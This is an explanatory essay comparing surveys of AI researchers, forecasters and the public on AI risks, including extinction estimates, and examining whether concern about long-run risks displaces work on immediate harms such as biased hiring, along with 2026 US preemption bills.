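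The law could still lead a customer-centred developer to fix the bias in the schedule, even one who thinks the tool's users are responsible for it. If employers could lose a lawsuit over the bias, fixing it would become part of serving the customer.

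## How expert and public rankings depend on the question asked

Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers produced different but compatible results on existential risk, because one measured what worried researchers most and the other collected probability estimates. In the first, from mid-2024, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the second, from October 2023, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Other surveys, on how severe a harm could be within five years or how many people AI might kill by 2100, have produced still other rankings.

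### The one greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2024 survey from University College London (UCL). The researchers emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, most of them from people at universities or research organisations. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

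| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among the worries named, and bias, which ranks first in hiring, was eighth. No worry was dominant. Bias was named by 8% of women and 4% of men. Of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

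The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The team could have put a fear of losing control of AI under existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety or disempowerment. Those five categories add up to 12.0%, more than malicious use, though the true share may be lower because some answers count in more than one of them. Combining related categories would also raise the share for other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

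In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which gives the view of the team member who did most of the sorting, Karanam acknowledges that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worry about controlling advanced AI. Karanam also says that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a particular case. The others could have meant a deepfake scam or an engineered virus, so it isn't clear how many of these answers concerned immediate harms.

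### The probability of something like extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The 2,778 respondents had all published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Everyone estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nearly everyone also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

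| Outcome | Share who gave it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment at any time | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 51% |

The last outcome is a special case of the one above it, so it can't be more probable. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, but a four-point gap between two random groups could also be luck. The gap still doubled the median answer, from 5% to 10%, because just over half of the group that was given a cause answered at least 10%.

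About half of the respondents also rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Of them, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. Biased AI systems, for example in hiring, ranked sixth, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

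Many people must have been seriously concerned about false information and also thought extinction fairly likely. If 86% of a group chose substantial or extreme concern about false information and 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, then at least 24% did both (86 + 38 − 100). Someone who did both could easily have told the UCL team that misinformation was their greatest worry, perhaps because they see false stories every day and think there is a 90% chance that extinction will never happen.

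Out of every 100 researchers, 38 gave extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance. If the two surveys describe the same population, at most 3.4 of those 38 named existential risk as their greatest worry. Counting all five categories about advanced AI raises that maximum to 12, so more than two-thirds of the researchers who saw a substantial chance of disaster would have written about something else.

Answers also depend on the period people have in mind. UCL's question gave no dates, and people asked what worries them will probably think first about the present. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% over a century, with the same risk every year, would put it at about 0.5% over the next five years (1 − 0.9^(1/20)). That person could reasonably rank extinction below job losses in UCL's survey and give it a high probability in the other.

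### The dispute over method

O'Donovan's team and AI Impacts each think the other's survey is flawed. O'Donovan's team objects that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking everyone for a probability hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, replies to its critics in *FAQ* that 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, compared with 4% for UCL, and that UCL reports no attempt to measure whether respondents differed from non-respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues give UCL's response rate as 7.6%. The two UCL figures count different things. Of those invited, 7.6% (7,595 people) started the survey, 5.3% (5,318) finished it and 4.3% (4,260) were included in the analysis. The 7.6% figure is the closer comparison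 because AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. AI Impacts' response rate was still about twice as high, helped by a $50 payment.

A low response rate matters most if people who fear AI are more willing to answer. Grace gives good reasons to think this bias did not produce the AI Impacts result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people had the same median answer, 5%, as the whole sample.

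This defence deals with who answered, but O'Donovan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can give a meaningful answer. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and change with the wording, but argues that they still disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Grace also cites an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean a chance that small, since they could have entered 0% or 1%. That is a fair point about researchers who work with numbers, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement.

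The UCL survey doesn't fully support O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. An open question about respondents' greatest worry would also give a low figure for extinction if they all thought it had a 10% chance but worried more about something else.

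Both surveys are more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are better evidence of how questions affect answers than of what researchers think at the end of 2026.

### Severity over five years

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how much harm each kind of risk would do. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. They surveyed 272 experts on AI risk over three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 completed every round.

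The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The first scenario was business as usual, in which nobody adds new protections against AI risks. In the second, governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

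| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

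Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, that number fell to five, including environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment, but every risk stayed above 5%. Only 34 experts felt qualified to rate environmental harm, compared with 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency.

"Catastrophe" here means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy, which is a much lower threshold than extinction. Fraud could conceivably reach the financial threshold without any advance in AI. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Five years at that rate would total nearly $105 billion.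 AI is not behind all of that crime, and an expert might not add the years together, but an expert could still give a high figure for "catastrophe" without fearing runaway AI.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, also told the experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by the most severe one. A global loss of privacy that killed nobody therefore counts at the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

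Risks can also rank differently by average severity than by chance of catastrophe, although both measures come from the same answers. Competition between developers or states has the same average severity as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is almost five percentage points lower. One expert, thinking of systems for hiring, credit, health care and criminal justice, gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm (level 3) and a 30% chance of severe harm (level 4). The average is 3.3, close to the panel's 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, but the expert gave discrimination no chance of causing catastrophe.

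Average severity ratings can hide large differences in expected harm because the levels are one point apart on the scale but differ greatly in the harm they cover. Level 3 covers up to 99 casualties, and level 5 covers more than a million deaths. Someone certain of level 3 has an average of 3, and so does someone who splits the probability equally between levels 1 and 5. The first expects at most 99 casualties, while the second expects at least 500,000 deaths. The probabilities of catastrophe are therefore a better guide to expected harm than the average severities.

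Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate, and the 18 probabilities can't simply be added up to get one. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But if one disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, could count under most of the headings, the chance might be little higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

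The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general, because some members had nominated themselves and members rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues point out both problems, and add that specialists in a danger often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do.

### Ratings by sector

The surveys by UCL and AI Impacts asked about AI in general, although Jakesch and colleagues had found that people's priorities change with the setting. The Delphi study did ask how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* names information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. In the information sector, which includes publishing and telecommunications, experts were most concerned about disinformation and loss of privacy. In national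 security they were most concerned about weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, and in finance about fraud, insecure AI systems and system failures.

Health care had a median rating of 4, or highly vulnerable, for loss of privacy, for discrimination, and for overreliance and unsafe use. The study therefore gives no reason to rank one of these harms above the others. The most urgent danger in triage is split across several categories. The definition of overreliance and unsafe use mentions medical emergencies, so it would cover a patient who trusts a chatbot's advice to stay at home. A sepsis alarm that fails to sound would fit better under another category, for AI that doesn't work reliably.

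Driving is harder to find in the results. Transport shares a sector with shops, warehouses and utilities, so a high rating could be about the power grid, and a low one wouldn't show that experts thought robotaxis were safe. Hiring is also hard to isolate. Employment agencies belong to a sector for management and support services, but every sector hires people, so an expert who rated health care as highly vulnerable to discrimination might have been thinking of patients or of applicants for nursing jobs.

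Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. One expert asked whether a rating of harm should count all of those deaths, or only those that the most plausible alternative would have avoided. If the alternative is a costly blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover, the formula may have caused few additional deaths. This problem affects any rating of harm in medicine. Official records of crashes by human drivers provide a baseline for driving, but the Delphi experts had to choose their own.

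### Why overreliance ranks 8th and 20th

Besides rating severity, every expert chose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%). Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th by this measure but 20th by average severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that different people answered the two questions. All the experts could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only the roughly 41% of the panel who said they had expertise in it could rate its severity. The others may have chosen it because they had heard a lot about it. If so, the specialists should have chosen it less often than the others did, which anyone could check in the study's public data.

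The other explanation is that the severity scale misses part of what concerns people about overreliance. The study defines overreliance to include emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI, and weaker autonomy and social ties. The scale has ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but none of them is loneliness or dependence. It would capture a death caused by bad medical advice but might not capture a million people becoming somewhat more isolated. This explanation seems the stronger of the two because it follows from the definitions, though both could be true.

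A person choosing three concerns may also consider how common a harm is or how often they see it in their own life. The severity question is about how bad a harm could get. Overreliance may well be widespread and mild, which would put it fairly high in the ranking of concerns and low in the ranking of severity.

### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That would be more than 800 million people, about 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold.

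The forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is partly because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster could grow into a catastrophe, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

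These figures don't account for how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepts both forecasts for 2100 and thinks the scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 6%. Someone who gives rapid progress a 90% chance would put it at 9.2%. Experts who agree on how dangerous each kind of progress is can therefore still disagree about how urgent the danger is.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often from transport accidents. A fault across a whole robotaxi fleet might kill 50 people, though a single crash couldn't.

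The threshold explains much, but not all, of the difference between LEAP's low figures and the Delphi study's high ones. The LEAP experts give the smaller disaster a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which makes the overall chance by then about 16% (62% × 25%). The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50, with the same financial loss. Part of the remaining gap may be because LEAP required a single event, while harm in the Delphi study could build up over five years or consist of damage to democracy. The Delphi panel may also have been more pessimistic.

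### The same question put to different people

In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the medians: 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk. The specialists' figure was more than 12 times the superforecasters', and the question's wording can't explain the gap because every group answered the same question. In LEAP, however, superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a slightly higher chance than the experts did, so they aren't more sceptical about every danger.

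The highest figures come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field and in AI safety asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think such a disaster very unlikely seldom work on preventing it or get invited to a summit about it, so the median reflects the beliefs of a selected group rather than those of AI experts in general.

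The figure isn't directly comparable with LEAP's either, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without mass deaths, or lose a tenth of its population in a disaster and remain in control. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely.

The attendees also rated where their community should put more resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They gave an average of +0.78 to preventing people from using AI to seize power, and −0.14 to preventing a takeover by AI that acts against human intentions. They were judging marginal value, the harm that the next unit of effort would prevent, so the negative average doesn't mean they thought an AI takeover was unlikely. A large danger can score lower if many people already work on it.

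The AI Impacts survey contains a similar split. Of the researchers who read a short argument that advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other AI problems. On another question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Grace and colleagues defined that research broadly, as work to reduce risks from AI, and adding bias to the list of examples did not change the answers.

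### What the public puts first

The British public and AI researchers rank AI harms similarly when both choose from the same list. In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked people how AI could negatively affect people's lives, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers the same question a year later. Both groups' top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

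The list also shows that the form of a question matters. The UCL researchers answered it in the same survey as the open question about their greatest worry. Use of data without consent was among their top three harms when they could tick as many as they liked, but when they had to write down one worry, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned the sources of training data. Ticking a harm takes little effort and doesn't mean leaving out another, so harms that almost everyone accepts as real tend to rank high on a list, while people tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first.

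The public and the researchers disagreed much more about whether AI is worth its risks. Among the public, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. This gap seems to come mainly from different views of the benefits, since 36% of the public and less than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. Similarly, a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

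The public is gloomier than experts about AI overall but considers disasters less likely. In LEAP, members of the public gave a 35% chance to an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. People who don't expect a great disaster can still think AI will do more harm than good if they expect it to bring them scams and worse customer service without any benefits.

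The ONS ranking is three years old and covers one country, so it is weak evidence of what people elsewhere fear most now. A single poll also cannot show whether hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about everyday harms. Researchers have tested this by varying what people read.

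## Whether attention to long-run risks displaces work on immediate harms

Critics of the 2023 statements said that talk of extinction draws attention, money and lawmaking away from people whom AI is already harming. To test this causal claim, researchers have to compare what happened to work on immediate harms with what would have happened if fewer people had worried about long-run risks.

Whether attention to long-run risks displaces spending on immediate harms depends on how much would have been spent on those harms without it, which neither the actual amount nor its share of the total can show. Suppose foundations spend $100 million on AI harms, half of it on immediate ones, and a few years later spend $300 million, with $80 million going to immediate harms. The share has fallen from 50% to 27%, but the amount has risen by 60%. If the foundations would have spent the same $80 million without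 any interest in long-run risks, that interest displaced nothing. If they would have spent $120 million, it displaced $40 million even though spending rose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to two questions about public debate: whether talk of existential risk caused a given change, and whether the change actually hurt work on present harms.

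The answer may differ between newspaper readers, researchers, funders and legislators. A reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a foundation that spends more on one has less money left for the other.

### What people worry about after reading the news

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences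 in writing style would not affect the answers.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was over the next ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

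| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

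Six of the seven estimates are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall. Judging by the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two impact estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. So headlines about catastrophe probably don't distract people much from immediate harms, but a small effect is still possible.

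Participants could also rate every outcome a ten, so worrying more about one risk didn't require them to worry less about another. They rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms, which suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't adequately capture the difference between extinction and a biased decision. We can't infer from a single reading of five headlines how years of news coverage affect people, let alone budgets or laws. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

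For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lowest, with existential risk last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

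If warnings of extinction move so few people to act, they are unlikely to be drawing many campaigners away from immediate harms. But messages about inequality, the theme closest to discrimination, also did badly, so fewer warnings about extinction would not necessarily produce a movement against biased hiring software. The method also can't measure displacement directly, because the scores are relative and one message can gain only if others lose. The respondents also didn't have to take any action. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

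Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and want public support for rules that would reduce AI's most severe risks. To win that support, they recommend campaigning on jobs and children. If others take this advice, campaigners concerned about long-run risks will give immediate harms more publicity. Whether workers and children also get better protection depends on which laws the campaigners then ask for.

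### Separate research communities

Roytburg and Miller measured how much AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers collaborate with each other. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within one community. If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

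Few people connect safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. But any network with a few very prolific authors depends heavily on them, and the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels.

Their numbers don't support their further claim that the connections are unusually fragile. After they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. With shuffled labels it fell by almost the same amount, from 86.4% to 47.5%. The distances between researchers are better evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

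But 51% of the authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both lists. A single keyword could put someone in this mixed group, so many of its members may have little interest in the other subject. Even so, the communities are probably less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

Separation between two fields isn't evidence that one is displacing the other. Both could double in size without sharing a single author, and neither would have taken anything from the other. Displacement can also happen without separation. If a laboratory whose members all write papers together abandoned its work on bias to study biological weapons, work on immediate harms would lose all of that laboratory's effort.

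The similar numbers of safety and ethics papers don't settle the question either, because nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety had attracted less interest. Roytburg and Miller describe the argument that a focus on existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention, but don't try to decide whether it is right. Their study is good evidence that the two communities miss chances to learn from each other.

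### Attention and grants since 2023

The sudden interest in existential risk in the spring of 2023 let people look for displacement as it happened. The early signs were mostly against it. Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias were higher after that spring than in the months before. Several prominent critics of the focus on extinction, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers more quickly.

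Some displacement could still have occurred despite these increases, because ChatGPT had raised interest in all AI topics. In a regression that controlled for this, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer searches for AI ethics and moderately fewer for copyright, but with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other topics showed no clear effect. The regression could not account for every news event that affected both kinds of search, and many searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI.

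More recently, an immediate harm seems to have drawn more public interest to AI regulation than the risk of extinction has. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the news was full of stories about chatbots and suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low throughout, despite the open letters and summits.

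Grants to organisations that work on immediate harms also continued after the spring of 2023. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders, gave several of these organisations larger grants than before. The table shows the grants as yearly amounts because they covered different periods.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
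| Ford to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, without saying by when.

Given these grants, a sudden collapse in funding for work on immediate harms is very unlikely. A gradual decline is harder to rule out, because foundations can take months to approve a grant and years to change their priorities. The recipients were also among the best-known critics of the 2023 letters, so the dispute may have helped them raise money that less famous groups did not get. DAIR had also received $1 million over two years from MacArthur in 2021, and unless that grant was renewed, its yearly income from the two foundations would have dropped from about $833,000 to $550,000.

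Newer figures are much larger, but the clearest ones are proposals or targets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that a bill drafted in June would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That money would go mostly to standards and oversight of advanced AI, but Congress has not approved it. According to Campus Technology, Raise US, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, aims to raise $1 billion to help American workers. That money would address an immediate harm, but the target doesn't show how much anyone has given.

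Even actual spending would be hard to classify. A federal centre that writes standards for testing models could help prevent both a cyberattack and a wrong diagnosis. Much of the work on long-run risks also takes place inside frontier companies, which seldom publish how much they spend on each kind of harm. Comparing grants to nonprofits would miss that money.

### Trading state laws for federal ones

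Early policies differed in how much attention they gave immediate harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that concern about existential risk was diverting resources and legislative attention, called the order quite comprehensive. The UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later gave immediate harms less attention. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international efforts and national laws were better suited to problems such as bias. President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on both kinds of harm, in January 2025.

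Congress could displace work on immediate harms more directly through a bargain. To get federal rules for frontier models, supporters might accept federal preemption, which would cancel state laws that protect people from everyday AI decisions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). After that defeat, anyone who wanted to override state laws had a reason to offer something in return.

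The Great American AI Act, a House bill drafted in June 2026, was a bargain of this kind. LawAI, a legal think tank, reports that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the cyber capabilities of a new frontier model, Mythos, had motivated her. Her concern about a severe risk therefore helped produce a bill that would weaken the states' power to regulate AI.

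Whether immediate harms would lose from such a bargain depends on which state laws it overrides. The main federal proposals of 2026 differ considerably.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Laws on everyday AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Laws on how AI models are developed, for three years | Mostly kept, with some losses on data and privacy |
| Federal Trade Commission statement (proposed, July) | Laws that conflict with federal regulation | At risk, including Colorado's |
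| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July) | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked in October) | Most of California's and New York's frontier laws | Not the target |
| FRONTIER Act (revision outlined in November) | State laws weaker than the bill | Kept |

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan comes closest to a real exchange, since Californians would have lost some protection against immediate harms in return for federal audits of the largest developers. States would have kept their power over how people use AI, but not over how companies build it. According to Your AI Reference (2026), the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another, AB 1008, which concerns personal information. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state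 laws* (2026) describes the main bargain and reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Companies could also have used the line between building and using AI to challenge state laws in court. If a state required a company to test its hiring model for bias before selling it, the company could have argued that the rule regulated development and was therefore void for three years, even though its purpose was to protect job applicants. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

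The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It ties the override to developers' duties on catastrophic risk from frontier models, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties to publish information about risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. It would keep general laws, protections for minors, and state rules for the people and companies that use AI. An employer would therefore still have to comply with the Illinois law against discriminatory hiring tools and with New York City's audit requirement.

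Anthropic's draft bill would also mainly affect state laws on catastrophic risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of casualties or damage above the thresholds in California's SB 53. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic's estimate that the bill would replace almost all of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws regulate frontier developers and don't cover hiring or medical triage.

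The people angriest about Anthropic's draft AI safety bill were those most worried about catastrophe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports their complaint that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, also read the draft as removing state courts' general powers to restrain companies. If that reading is right and judges applied the wording broadly, the bill could also make it harder to stop a model causing ordinary harm.

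Anthropic says it will revise the section of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said the override was meant to be narrow. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept their common law on liability. A person injured by an AI product could therefore still sue under state law.

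Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was designed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, including hiring, came under pressure without any such bargain. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

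Colorado residents lost protection against an immediate harm, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI in exchange. The Trump administration's general opposition to state regulation explains the federal pressure on Colorado better than concern about catastrophe does. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed its statement that federal regulation could override a law like Colorado's. EPIC says the commission has no power to do this.

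The White House has also opposed state laws on long-run risks. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In cases like these, people who want laws against discrimination have the same opponent as those who want laws to prevent catastrophes.

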